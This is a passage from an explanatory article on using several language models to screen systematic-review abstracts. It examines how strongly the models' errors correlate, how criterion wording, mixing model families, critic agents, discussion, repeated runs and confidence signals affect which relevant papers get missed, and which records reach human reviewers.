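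The models agreed on some vaguely worded criteria but not on others. They agreed well (0.876) on whether a flaw in code design played "an important part" in a study, but hardly at all (0.259) on whether a paper mentioned the ranking of technical debt only in passing. Models can agree on a vague criterion because they all interpret it in the same way, which may not be the way the reviewers intended.

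Some of the disagreement on whole records comes from some models being stricter than others. In the 5% sample, nine of the 36 pairs had an AC1 below 0.80, and each of those pairs included GPT-4o or GPT-4.1. On the full benchmark, these two models kept about 20% of the records, while the other seven kept between 9% and 16%. A panel that includes one of them will flag many records because that model is more lenient.

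The team then rewrote the criteria of the seven difficult reviews. They expanded abbreviations, split compound conditions, turned negative statements into positive ones, and removed conditions that can't be judged from an abstract, such as the year of publication. They had chosen these reviews partly because agreement on them was low, assuming that more agreement would bring more accuracy. Across the criteria, mean agreement (AC1) rose from 0.847 to 0.866, but mean correlation with the human decisions (MCC) fell from 0.12 to 0.11.

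In individual reviews, models can agree more without making better decisions. In one review, human reviewers had included all 23 sampled papers. After rewriting, the models' agreement (AC1) on the first criterion rose from 0.759 to 0.920, but they still excluded 89% of the papers, down from 91%. In a review of diversity among software developers, agreement rose significantly on two exclusion criteria while average sensitivity fell from 2% to zero.

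One criterion in a review of prototyping excluded both papers that were not in English and papers that described prototypes without discussing method. Agreement between models on this criterion was low, with an AC1 of 0.475. After the team split the criterion, the models agreed perfectly on the language condition, but their AC1 on the method condition was only 0.416. Huotala and colleagues take this as clear evidence that compound criteria should be split. Splitting does show which condition causes the disagreement, but here it didn't make that condition any easier to apply.

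The rewriting helped in some cases. With it, DeepSeek V4 Pro missed 74 of the 107 relevant papers instead of 95. Improving just one model could also make disagreement more useful, because any paper that only DeepSeek keeps would go to human reviewers.

### What can mislead every model at once

*Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* gives more detail on where shared misses come from. It compared human and model decisions on 1,044 records from six other reviews in software engineering and sorted 108 disagreements by cause. In most of the reviews, the models were Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini. In 36 cases, the largest group, the models inferred a topic that the abstract didn't support. Another 23 disagreements were about whether the topic was central enough, and 19 were about the boundaries of a term. In 13, the abstract left out something essential. Human error explained only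 five, a much smaller share than in the rheumatology study, but here a case counted as human error only if the reviewers changed their minds after reading a model's reasons.

In the review of time pressure in software engineering, for example, both models wrongly excluded a paper that the two human screeners thought clearly belonged in the next stage. Its abstract mentioned time pressure only in a vague final sentence, which reported that competition, time pressure and an engaging environment together help people develop their skills. The screeners expected the full text to show what the paper contributed on the subject.

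None of the usual ways of combining two models' decisions would have kept the paper. The researchers know the models missed it only because people also screened every record.

The same review also had 15 wrong inclusions where the question was whether time pressure was central enough to the paper. In many of them, GPT-4.1 mini kept papers that mentioned time pressure only as a motivation, while Gemini correctly excluded them. Because the models disagreed, these papers would have gone to human reviewers, and the review's human screeners had rejected them based on the title and abstract.

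In another case from this review, both models correctly kept a study that both people had overlooked, about time pressure and improvisation in a software team. The votes split the same way as for the missed abstract, with two models on one side and two people on the other, so someone has to read the record to find out who is right.

The wording of the instructions can also mislead every model. A paper qualified for the time-pressure review if it met either of two inclusion criteria, but the models tended to require both. When the researchers reran the screening with each criterion judged separately and a program combining the answers, they found four relevant papers that the models had wrongly excluded. Another model given the same instructions might well have made the same mistake.

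The researchers therefore recommend asking about each criterion separately. Huotala and colleagues got slightly worse results when they calculated the overall decision from the models' answers on each criterion. Average misses rose from 212 to 222 of roughly 360 relevant papers, though their method wasn't quite the same because the models still judged all the criteria in one prompt. The way the criteria combine also matters. If a paper has to meet every criterion, one mistaken answer is enough to exclude it, but if it only has to meet one of two, a correct answer on one can make up for a mistake on the other.

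Terms with unclear boundaries caused disagreements in a review of studies carried out in the "software industry". One model excluded a study at Volvo Trucks because it didn't count the company as part of that industry, although the researcher counted any company that develops software. Gemini, by contrast, accepted papers with almost any mention of industrial relevance. Keeping every paper that either Gemini or GPT-4.1 mini kept would have left 228 papers and a kappa of 0.13 with the human decisions. The researchers instead added Claude Haiku 4.5 and required all three models to agree, which left 43 papers and a kappa of 0.77. They changed the rule partly because Gemini had performed badly, so the higher kappa is not a fair test of unanimity.

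Models may also learn the same misconception from public text. The paper's example is the belief that code reviews mainly catch functional defects, when studies have found that they mostly catch maintainability problems. Models from different companies could all have learned this misconception, and it could affect a panel's decisions on every abstract about code review.

The researchers advise looking for such misunderstandings by running several models and studying the records on which they disagree, because there is little to learn from easy decisions. This method would find the Volvo Trucks study if another model had kept it. It would miss the time-pressure abstract, which a team could find only by reading records that both models had excluded.

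## How often different models make the same errors on other tasks

Screening studies seldom report how strongly models' errors correlate, but the correlation can sometimes be calculated from their published counts. On the Cochrane searches that Sanghera and colleagues repeated, the correlation between two strong models' misses was about 0.3 to 0.4. On the gaze records, it was about 0.17 between GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3. Each of these figures is based on 30 or fewer shared misses. Researchers who study language models as judges of other text have measured the correlation directly, with more models and many more errors. Their tasks resemble screening in that every model reads the same text and chooses from a fixed set of answers.

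### Nine judges and 100 human answers per item

Kohli tested nine models from seven families, where a family is one developer's line of models, such as Meta's Llama. An answer counted as wrong if it differed from the most common of the 100 human answers, and the models were each wrong on between 28% and 36% of the 1,000 sentence pairs. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.16 to 0.60 and averaged 0.391, so the nine models together provided about as much information as 2.2 independent votes.

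The majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs. Kohli also simulated nine independent models with the same tendencies to confuse particular answers, estimated separately for easy, medium and hard pairs, and their majority was right about 94% of the time. Shared difficulty explained only 6.8% of the gap, but Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, which misses pairs that are easy for people and hard for models. Why the models make the same errors matters little to a review team, which loses any paper that every model excludes.

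Kohli's accuracy figures for each way the votes could split show where the majority's 280 errors were.

| Split of the nine votes | Items | Majority wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–0 | 319 | 29 | 9% |
| 8–1 | 178 | 38 | 21% |
| 7–2 | 132 | 49 | 37% |
| 6–3 | 144 | 51 | 35% |
| 5–4 | 116 | 62 | 53% |
| Votes for all three answers | 111 | 51 | 46% |

The error rate more than doubled when there was a single dissenting vote, so even one was a useful sign. Reading only the most divided items (the last three rows) would have cut the queue from 681 items to 371, but caught 59% of the majority's errors instead of 90%.

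All nine models got the same 51 items wrong, but some of these errors are debatable. Thirty-six of the items came from the third on which people disagreed most, and on average 35% of people had chosen the models' answer. Ambiguity doesn't explain everything, though, because even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models together gave only as much information as 2.7 independent votes.

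Kohli estimates that ten people would count as 4.0 to 5.8 votes, depending on the dataset. That comparison favours people, because Kohli sampled each simulated human vote independently from the recorded answers, and the majority of those answers defined what was correct.

Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and adding randomness to the answers hardly changed the correlation. Asking the models to reason step by step raised it to 0.456 and lowered the majority's accuracy to 69.2%. Kohli also ran two tasks with only two possible answers, which makes them closer to screening. The average correlation was 0.33 when models chose between two explanations of a story and 0.44 when they picked the better of two chatbot responses. In both tasks the best single model was more accurate than the majority.

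### Accurate models share more of their errors

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one public set of multiple-choice questions and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first set and 42% on the second. If they had picked wrong answers at random, they would have matched 33% and 13% of the time.

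This measure allows a comparison of what makes models alike, though it is no use for keep-or-exclude decisions, where two wrong answers always match. On the first set, two models of average accuracy from different companies gave the same wrong answer in 60% of the cases where both were wrong. In Kim and colleagues' regression, the figure rises to 74% if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average. Coming from the same company adds only two percentage points.

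More recent models show the same tendency. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two responses to a prompt. On 400 such choices from the RewardBench benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Five small open models were less accurate, at 66%, but their errors were also less correlated, at 0.20.

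The strong models' errors are more correlated, but these models share fewer errors in total. At these averages, two of the strong models would both be wrong on about 5% of the choices, and two of the small ones on about 16%. Disagreement would expose only about 40% of a strong model's errors, compared with 53% of a small one's. A team that switches to better models can therefore expect to make fewer wrong decisions but to catch a smaller share of them through disagreement.

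Faulty reference labels may account for some of the correlation among accurate models. If 5% of the RewardBench labels were wrong, and the models otherwise erred independently on 3.3% of the choices, each would score 92% and their errors would correlate at 0.56. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of the labels barely changed the correlation among the small models, but those models were wrong so often that a few bad labels could make little difference. Faulty labels are less likely to explain the results on a second dataset, where the three strong models were right only 71% of the time and their errors correlated at 0.60. About a quarter of the labels would have to be wrong to produce that correlation.

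*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) examined 37 models' answers to more than 12,000 exam questions. Every pair of models chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict, and all 37 were wrong on 160 questions. On seven questions, at least 36 models gave the same "wrong" answer, and six of those questions had an incorrect answer key or more than one correct option. Such near-unanimity was rare, so little can be inferred from these cases about the other questions that every model got wrong. But they suggest rechecking the label first when almost every model gives the same answer and the label differs.

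### When every model is wrong

A team can't work out how often three or more agents all fail from the correlations between pairs, as a small example shows. Two panels each have three agents, A, B and C, and each panel judges four records.

| Record | Wrong in the first panel | Wrong in the second panel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody | A, B and C |
| 2 | A and B | A |
| 3 | A and C | B |
| 4 | B and C | C |

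In both panels, each agent is wrong on two records and each pair is wrong together on one, as expected if their errors were independent. The error correlation is therefore zero for every pair. But the agents in the first panel are never all wrong on the same record, while those in the second are all wrong on one record in four.

Chen's 67 models came from 21 providers and ranged from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 down to small open models. All of them got 5.2% of the mathematics problems wrong, which is only 17 problems (95% confidence interval 3.0% to 8.1%). Chen calculated that they would all fail on 2.1% to 2.3% of problems, depending on the method, if their joint failures followed from their pairwise correlations alone and difficulty varied smoothly from problem to problem.

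The prediction fell further short as the panel grew. It was exact for two models, but for all 67 the true rate of total failure was about two and a half times the predicted rate. Chen attributes this to a small group of problems that every model fails. A smooth model of difficulty implies that one more model always has some chance of solving a problem that the others failed, so the predicted rate keeps falling towards zero as the panel grows. The true rate stops falling if some problems are beyond all the models.

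All 67 models also failed on 13 of 298 harder mathematics problems, and all 18 models tested on programming failed on 5 of 63 problems. These counts are small, and a faulty answer key would also make every model look wrong on the same problem.

On each of Chen's multiple-choice science questions, by contrast, at least one model was right, since with so many models, one is likely to guess correctly. In screening, a lucky guess could also save a relevant paper, since one vote to keep it would send it to human reviewers. But a model that guesses would also send them many irrelevant records.

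An average correlation between agents' errors can make a large panel look safer than it is, even when measured carefully. A review team with three or more agents should therefore count the relevant papers in its calibration sample that all the agents excluded.

### How far the figures apply to screening

Of these tasks, matching résumés to jobs is the closest to screening. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, on a scale from 1 to 10. The researchers rated 450 of the pairs of résumé and job themselves and subtracted their rating from each model's. These differences correlated at about 0.65 between models from different companies. The correlation probably overstates how much error the models share, because any oddity in the human rating enters both models' differences and makes them more similar.

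The same experiment simulated 20 firms hiring for the same job. Each firm used a randomly chosen model and interviewed its top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had chosen at random, the figure would have been 0.3%, and if they had all ranked applicants identically, 75%. The models therefore rejected many of the same people, but far fewer than a single model would have. Some of those applicants were surely unsuitable, so not all of these shared rejections were errors.

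Screening differs from these tasks in ways that could raise or lower the correlation. Sensitivity depends on errors on relevant records, but most of the published figures cover all items together. Kohli also gives results separately for each correct answer, and these imply average correlations of 0.47, 0.34 and 0.48, so errors are still correlated among items with the same correct answer.

The models also shared a bias towards answering "contradiction", which was correct for only 16.5% of the sentence pairs but accounted for about half of the cases in which all nine models were wrong. Screening models can similarly share a bias towards exclusion. The 2026 models that Huotala and colleagues tested were all strict, and models that all require explicit evidence in the abstract will tend to reject the same vaguely written papers.

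For planning, a correlation of about 0.2 to 0.6 between two agents' errors is plausible. If each agent misses 10% of 200 relevant records, both would miss the same 6 to 13 records. That range is wide enough that a team would still need to measure how often its own agents miss the same records.

### Mixing model families

Many people who build panels, including Hilkenmeier and colleagues, recommend using models from different families. They expect models from different developers to make different mistakes because their training data and methods differ. Four research groups have compared error correlations within and across families.

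| Models and task | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli: nine models, sentence pairs | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Chen: 15 models, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen: 15 models, harder questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Gorbett and colleagues: 15 open models, true and false claims | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Hossain and colleagues: six leading models, better of two responses | 0.40 | 0.42 |

Using models from different families usually lowers the correlation between their errors slightly. In the example of 200 relevant records, lowering it by 0.05 means about one fewer relevant paper is missed, and lowering it by 0.10 means about two fewer.

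Gorbett and colleagues tested whether the lower correlation reduces false agreement. Their family comparison uses probes, simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activations whether a claim is true, rather than the models' written answers. With one type of probe, both models in a pair accepted 9.8% of false claims when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they came from different families. With another type, the rate was lower for same-family pairs (8.4%) than for different-family pairs (8.9%), even though the correlation was again lower for different-family pairs (0.35, against 0.42 for same-family pairs).

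Mixing model families made little difference for two reasons. About half of the false agreement would have occurred even if the probes' errors had been independent, because each probe was often wrong. Two of the five families also contributed only one model each, and these models were less accurate than average, which raised false agreement in the mixed pairs. Without those two families, mixing reduced false agreement by about one percentage point with the first type of probe and not at all with the second. False agreement varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29% depending on the models and the dataset.

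Kohli's most quoted result is that the three most correlated pairs all came from different families: Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.60), GPT-4o with Claude (0.59) and Mistral Large 3 with DeepSeek-V3 (0.56). This is weaker evidence than it seems, because only two of the 36 pairs came from the same family. If family made no difference, the top three would still all be mixed pairs 84% of the time. The result does show that models from different families can be very alike, so different brand names don't prove independence.

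In another test, Kohli kept only the most accurate model from each family. The resulting seven models had 1.93 effective votes, compared with 2.09 for an average group of seven. Kohli's selection excluded Llama 4 Scout, the model that had added most to the panel's independence, because Llama 4 Maverick, from the same family, was more accurate.

When pairing models, the specific model chosen matters more than its family. Gemini's errors correlated at 0.60 with Claude's but at 0.16 with Llama 4 Scout's. The published error rates imply that Gemini was right on about 26% of the items Claude got wrong, while Scout was right on about 56% of the items Gemini got wrong. On the 200 relevant records, a pair with a correlation of 0.16 would share about eight fewer misses than a pair with a correlation of 0.60. That reduction is several times the average gain from mixing families.

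A weaker model can reduce a panel's accuracy even if its errors correlate little with those of the other models. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the errors of leading models and small open ones correlated at only 0.07. Adding the five small models to six leading ones raised the effective number of votes from 1.88 to 3.83. However, the mixed panel's majority was right on 91.5% of the RewardBench choices, compared with 93.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone. On the second dataset, the mixed panel did best, with 71.3%.

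Under a unanimity rule, people do the extra work when models disagree. With the average accuracies and correlations from RewardBench, two leading models would share errors on 4.8% of items and disagree on 6.5%. Replacing one of them with a small open model would reduce the shared errors to 3.6% but raise the disagreements to 35%. Chen also found that mixing models of unequal quality usually made the majority vote less accurate than the best model alone. However, combining three different models of similar accuracy was better than combining three answers from the best one, by 2.7 percentage points on average.

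Pairing a language model with a model of a different design may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared how language models and two "decision models" judged essays, chatbot replies and other texts against fixed criteria. Decision models return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. On the most confident errors of a decision model called Jev, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts gave the same wrong answer, compared with 50.3% expected if errors were independent. For Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. Larger and more expensive language models made these errors too.

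The Decider is an adapted Qwen language model, so it is less independent of the other language models than its output format suggests. Part of the overlap in errors may also come from the human ratings. Rao and Callison-Burch found that Jev and the language models gave lower ratings than people on six of the seven sets with graded scales, which could happen if the raters followed unwritten conventions. Screening teams also have such conventions, and choosing different models will not recover a rule that is missing from the prompt.

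Mixing model families is still sensible when the models are equally good and cost about the same, since it rarely does harm. But it can't replace counting the relevant papers that a particular set of models all miss.

### Contradictions that prove a shared error

Such a count normally requires human decisions. Gorbett and colleagues devised a way to prove some shared errors without them. They use pairs of complementary claims, of which exactly one must be true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". Each model judges the two claims separately. A model that accepts both has accepted the false one, whichever one that is, and two models that both do so have made the same error.

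In the paper's worked example, two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of those 10, both models also accept the true claim, and this contradiction proves the shared error. In the other 4, at least one model rejects the true claim and so doesn't contradict itself, which means the check doesn't count the shared error. The proven rate of 6% is therefore a minimum, which the paper calls the consistency floor.

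The hardest case to detect is a shared flip, in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. Their answers are consistent and look exactly like two correct judgments. No analysis of the answers alone can set a useful upper limit on shared errors, because swapping which claim is true would turn a correct joint answer into a shared flip without changing anything the models wrote.

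The check misses every error made by a model that never contradicts itself, so the share of errors it finds depends on how the models answer. In the models' own yes-or-no answers, it found between 71% and 98% of the shared errors, depending on the dataset, but mainly because the models answered yes too often. After the researchers corrected for this, the share fell to between 30% and 78%. For one type of probe, trained on both claims of each pair, the share was as low as 5% on one dataset.

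Gorbett and colleagues also tried to identify which jointly accepted claims were false. They ranked the claims by the lower of the two probes' confidence scores. About 23% of the least confident tenth were false, compared with 10% of all jointly accepted claims. This method requires access to a model's internal activations, which companies don't usually provide for closed models.

A screening team could adapt the contradiction check by asking each agent, in separate requests, whether a record meets the criteria and whether it fails them. If two agents answer no to both questions, they have both rejected whichever statement is true, and the record should go to a person even though the agents agree. Those answers might also mean that the abstract contains too little information, but a person should read it in that case too. The check would not flag a paper like the one on time pressure in software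 engineering if both models consistently judged that it failed the criteria.

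## Repeated runs, critic agents and other signs of doubt

Besides comparing different models' answers, a team can look for unreliable decisions by running one model several times, having a second agent challenge the first one's answer, letting agents discuss a record, asking a model how sure it is, or training a separate classifier to pick out uncertain records. Some of these methods cost less than a panel of different models, and some might flag errors that every model on a panel makes. A random 20% of records contains about 20% of the errors, so a useful signal has to flag a much larger share of the errors than of the records.

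### Asking the same model again

Language models normally pick each word at random from a probability distribution, and a setting called temperature controls how often they pick a word other than the most likely one. Repeating a prompt therefore shows how strongly the model favours one answer. Self-consistency measures this as the share of runs that give the most common answer.

Repeated runs can expose errors that a model makes only some of the time, but they usually miss errors that it makes almost every time. If a model wrongly excludes a relevant record in 95% of runs, five runs will all exclude it 77% of the time (0.95⁵), leaving no disagreement to flag. If the model excludes the record in only half of its runs, five runs will all exclude it just 3% of the time.

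In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) measured how common firm errors are on difficult questions. Fifty-three participants in a graduate computer-science course put science and mathematics questions to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, asking each question 50 times, which produced 265,000 answers in total. The science questions had four options and the mathematics questions had whole-number answers. The rank correlation between self-consistency and whether the most common answer was right ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, depending on the model and the questions, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

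The full GPT-4.1 was more consistent than GPT-4.1 mini but no more accurate. On the science questions, 77% of the full model's results had at least 80% agreement between runs, and 48% of those were wrong. The published averages also give the error rate among the less consistent results and their share of all errors.

| Model, science questions | Results below 80% agreement | Wrong below 80% | Wrong at 80% or above | Share of all errors below 80% |
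|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 23% | 65% | 48% | 29% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 38% | 68% | 36% | 53% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning step by step | 41% | 62% | 28% | 61% |

Someone who checked only the results where GPT-4.1 was inconsistent would have read 23% of all results and found 29% of the errors, hardly better than a random sample of the same size. Inconsistency was a more useful signal for the smaller model, but it still missed 39% to 47% of the errors.

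The 48% is not an estimate of how often a consistent screening decision is wrong, because GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, most screening decisions are easier than these questions, and a few of the questions had doubtful answer keys. Still, a smaller test with newer models had similar results. Claude Opus 4.7 gave the same answer in at least eight of ten runs on 88% of 48 science questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong.

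Some of the consistency came from the layout of the questions. When Ding shuffled the answer options, GPT-4.1 mini's most common answer had the same content as before for only 35% of the questions. Repeating an unchanged prompt can't reveal this kind of error. A screening team could change the order of the criteria between runs, though the experiment didn't test this.

Self-consistency was more useful for saving money. A rule that stopped sampling once the answers agreed needed about 20 runs per question instead of 50, with the same error rate. It was less useful for deciding which questions to pass from a cheaper model to a more expensive one. That approach answered at most 36% of questions correctly, while GPT-4.1 mini alone answered 40% correctly. Passing hard questions to the full GPT-4.1 gained little because the full model was no more accurate than the mini version.

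Comparing repeated runs can also miss every screening error. Yamoah, Schroeder and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening*, trained a small open model on 315 labelled abstracts from their own review of generative AI in computer-science education. They ran it on 8,277 other records, 34 of them relevant, at temperatures of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8. The model made the same decisions in all three runs, excluding 3 of the relevant papers (8.8%) and keeping 1,123 of the irrelevant ones (13.6%), so comparing the runs would have flagged none of these 1,126 errors.

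These identical runs may not show that the model was certain, because Yamoah and colleagues also state that it always chose the most likely word, which would make the temperature setting irrelevant. Repeated runs can also inflate measures of agreement. Kappa between the model and the human decisions was 0.045, but a version of kappa for several raters gave 0.603 when Yamoah and colleagues counted the human and the three runs as four raters, because the three runs agreed with one another.

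### A critic that must propose an alternative

Hu and colleagues, whose measles records appeared in the reanalysis by Hilkenmeier and colleagues, used a second agent as a critic instead of having it answer independently. The critic receives the same record and question, but its answer options omit the first agent's choice and include "None of Above". If the critic chooses "None of Above", the workflow treats the two agents as agreeing. If it chooses another label, more agents vote on the record. People then read the records on which the critic objected or the first agent stated low confidence.

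Making a critic agent choose a different label from the first agent's shows whether the first answer has a plausible rival. Two agents voting independently might both label a paper "primary research", and their votes would show no doubt. A critic that can't use that label might choose "conference abstract", which also shows the reviewer which two categories are being confused. In principle, this can expose an error that both agents would have made independently.

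The critic may choose the second-best answer even when the best one was right. An objection therefore shows that the model can find another answer, but not that it would have preferred that answer. The critic also isn't independent, because the missing option reveals the first agent's answer.

With GPT-4o on the measles records, the critic's objections correlated more strongly with the first agent's errors than low stated confidence did on study type (0.23 versus 0.17), but less strongly on whether the study was about people (0.16 versus 0.30) and whether it was about measles (0.31 versus 0.42). Study type had four categories, and the alternative a critic is forced to give is more informative when there are several to choose from. This may explain the critic's better result there, but one question is too few to establish it.

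The critic's objections had a correlation of only 0.14 with errors in the overall screening decision. If the critic objected to 20% of records, it would have flagged only about a third of the errors at that correlation.

The two signals worked better together, at least with some wordings of the question. The table shows how much people would read and what share of GPT-4o's errors they would correct, assuming they make no mistakes.

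| Question | Answers sent to people | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Study type | 27% | 69% |
| Human population | 7% | 73% |
| "Is this study reporting on measles disease?" | 27% | 67% |
| "Is the main focus of this study about measles disease?" | 17% | 21% |

With the "main focus" question, the signals were hardly better than a random sample at finding errors. Before human review, GPT-4o was more accurate with this wording (87%) than with "reporting on" (81%). After review, "reporting on" was more accurate (94% compared with 90%), partly because people read more of the answers to that question. A team that chose its prompt by the model's accuracy alone would have picked the wording that left more errors undetected.

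How well the signals worked also depended on the model. With Llama 3.1, people took on about 27% of the work but corrected only 14% of the errors in the overall decisions, fewer than expected from a random selection of the same size.

None of these figures shows how many relevant papers the workflow lost. Hu and colleagues report recall, but it almost always equals accuracy, as it would if it were an average of the recall for included and excluded records, weighted by the number of each.

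### A critic that sees the first decision

Godhwani and Benrimoh used a more conventional critic in the model pairs of their OLIVER pipeline. The critic sees the decision of the first model, the actor, and either supports or corrects it. Besides the rule that keeps a record if either model would, they tried letting the critic veto an inclusion and keeping a record only if both models would.

On the larger of their two psychiatric reviews, they paired Grok 4 Fast as actor with GPT-5 nano as critic.

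| Arrangement | Relevant papers found, of 71 | Irrelevant records kept |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast alone | 31 | 159 |
| Either model keeps | 31 | 396 |
| Critic can veto | 25 | 367 |
| Both must keep | 22 | 80 |

Even under the most lenient rule, Grok and the critic together found no more relevant papers than Grok alone, and they wrongly included more than twice as many irrelevant ones.

The comparison between the rules is unreliable, though. A veto rule and a rule that both models must keep a record should give the same results, since a single objection excludes the record under either one. Here they differ by 287 wrong inclusions. A larger inconsistency is that GPT-5 mini found 57 of the 71 papers alone, but only 39 when it was the actor under the rule that keeps a record if either model would. Adding a critic under that rule can't remove papers that the actor kept, so either the actor's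 decisions or the scoring must have changed between the tests. These results therefore can't isolate the critic's contribution.

### Does discussion remove errors or only disagreement?

Agents can also read one another's reasons and revise their answers. This could correct mistakes, but it could also persuade a correct agent to join an incorrect majority. The record would then no longer reach the queue for human review.

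*LLM-based Multi-Agent Collaboration for Abstract Screening towards Automated Systematic Reviews* (Akinseloyin, Jiang and Palade, 2026) compared independent voting with discussion on 28 medical reviews containing 66,622 records. Three inexpensive models (GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash) judged whether each record met each criterion. The study averaged their scores to rank the papers, with those most likely to qualify first. In the discussion version, each model received the others' answers and reasons and could change its own answer before the scores were averaged.

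They measured the work saved at 95% recall. This is the share of records that people can leave unread once they have found 95% of the relevant papers, minus the 5% that reading in random order would save.

| Method | Work saved, 8 diagnostic reviews | Work saved, 20 treatment reviews | Model cost, all 28 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent voting | 68.0% | 60.6% | $111 |
| Voting after discussion | 57.9% | 58.9% | $526 |
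| A stronger model as judge | 55.0% | 51.7% | $1,613 |

Discussion cost nearly five times as much as independent voting and saved less work. It helped the weakest model, Claude 3 Haiku, whose own ranking improved from 43.0% to 59.9% of work saved on the treatment reviews. But it also made the models' scores more alike, so averaging them gained less. Akinseloyin and colleagues attribute the advantage of independent voting to its more diverse scores.

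Their scoring may explain some of it too. Before the discussion, they scored each model's answer together with its written reasons, which allows fine distinctions between records. Afterwards, they scored only the answer (positive, negative or neutral) and used stated confidence to break ties. A coarser score can worsen a ranking even if the decisions are just as good. They also don't report how often all three models agreed on a wrong answer.

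Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, measured unanimous errors on general questions rather than screening. Three copies of the same small open model answered independently and then exchanged answers and reasons over three rounds. In a control condition, the copies reconsidered their answers for the same number of rounds without seeing one another's answers, which separates the effect of discussion from the effect of extra thinking time.

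Discussion raised accuracy by about one percentage point over a vote on the initial answers for two of the three models tested, and by a smaller, statistically inconclusive amount for the third. With discussion, the share of questions on which all three copies gave the same wrong answer was 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points higher than in the control condition. In longer discussions, the three copies together provided only about as much information as one independent voter.

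Discussion therefore removed far more disagreement than error. If the same increase applied to the 200 relevant records in the earlier screening example, the agents would unanimously exclude another 6 to 15 of them. The size of the effect may differ for panels of different models, which start out less alike than copies of one model.

A further test suggests that the agents often adopted an answer before working through the arguments. Batra and colleagues made agents answer after reading the others' messages but before writing any reasoning of their own. Among the agents that changed their answer in the discussion, 49% to 65% already gave the new answer at this point, depending on the model, compared with 13% to 35% in the control condition. The reasons an agent writes after a discussion are therefore a poor guide to whether it rechecked the record.

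Two earlier studies of discussion had similar findings. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, found that accuracy can fall during a discussion even when stronger models outnumber weaker ones, because models often abandon correct answers to agree with the others. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), which tested logical reasoning, found that majority pressure suppresses independent corrections. It also provides the best evidence in favor of discussion. Agents seldom overturned a wrong consensus, but when they did, the correction contributed more to final accuracy than any other kind of change.

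Workflows in which agents discuss a paper only after they disagree lose this benefit, because the agents never discuss papers they all excluded. A team that wants discussion should save the independent votes first and send human reviewers every record on which the agents initially disagreed, even if the agents later agree.

### Asking a model how sure it is

Stated confidence is the easiest signal to obtain, because the model only has to add a number or a word to its answer. It was a moderately good sign of error on the measles records, and a better one than the critic on two of three questions.

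Godhwani and Benrimoh were more negative, finding that single models' confidence was unreliable, especially for models that found many relevant papers. Averaging the confidence of an actor and a critic greatly improved it. But some of their figures are hard to reconcile. On the larger review, GPT-4o mini was right on 82% of records but had a calibration error (the average gap between stated confidence and the actual outcome) of 0.79. If the outcome was whether the decision was correct, the model must have stated almost no confidence in decisions that were mostly right. More likely, the calculation treated high confidence in an exclusion as high confidence that the paper belonged in the review, which would make a model look badly calibrated whenever it confidently excluded irrelevant papers.

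Ding compared three signals on the same 50 science questions with GPT-4.1 mini. The rank correlation with correctness was 0.31 for self-consistency, 0.21 for stated confidence, and 0.19 for the probability the model assigned to its most common answer being true. The uncertainty on each figure is much larger than the differences between them, and stated confidence was readable for only 39 of the questions. Combining all three signals gave 0.30, no better than self-consistency alone.

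### A separately trained classifier

A classifier trained on human decisions could add information that a language model lacks. Rahgozar and Mortezaagha (2026) tested this in *Auxiliary uncertainty signals for LLM-assisted systematic review screening*, using GPT-5.4 mini on eight reviews of drug classes. The reviews contained 6,932 records, of which 369 were relevant. Their classifier combined a language encoder trained on medical papers with a network linking similar papers. It labelled a record "maybe" when its probabilities for inclusion and exclusion differed by less than 0.15.

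They then varied what they told GPT-5.4 mini about the classifier's verdict. Cost is measured in tokens, the word fragments by which providers charge for text.

| Information given to GPT-5.4 mini | Recall | Work saved at 95% recall | Tokens per record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title and abstract only | 91% | 47% | 324 |
| Classifier's label and scores for every record | 92% | 52% | 416 |
| Classifier's label for every record | 91% | 47% | 363 |
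| Label and scores for "maybe" records only | 92% | 47% | 340 |
| Label and scores on a second pass, if the first answer sounded unsure | 90% | 48% | 323 |

Rahgozar and Mortezaagha recommend giving the scores only for "maybe" records, because this had the highest average recall at just 5% extra cost. But none of the differences in recall was statistically significant, and this option saved no more work than using the title and abstract alone. Giving the scores for every record saved five percentage points more work, at 28% extra cost. The p-value for that gain was 0.039, which is weak evidence when a study compares four options on several measures.

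The "maybe" label was little better than chance as a flag for human attention. It covered 14.5% of all records and 21% of the relevant ones. A looser definition of uncertainty covered 42% of all records and 53% of the relevant ones. The figures for relevant records include those that GPT-5.4 mini would have kept anyway, so they don't show how many of its misses the classifier would have caught.

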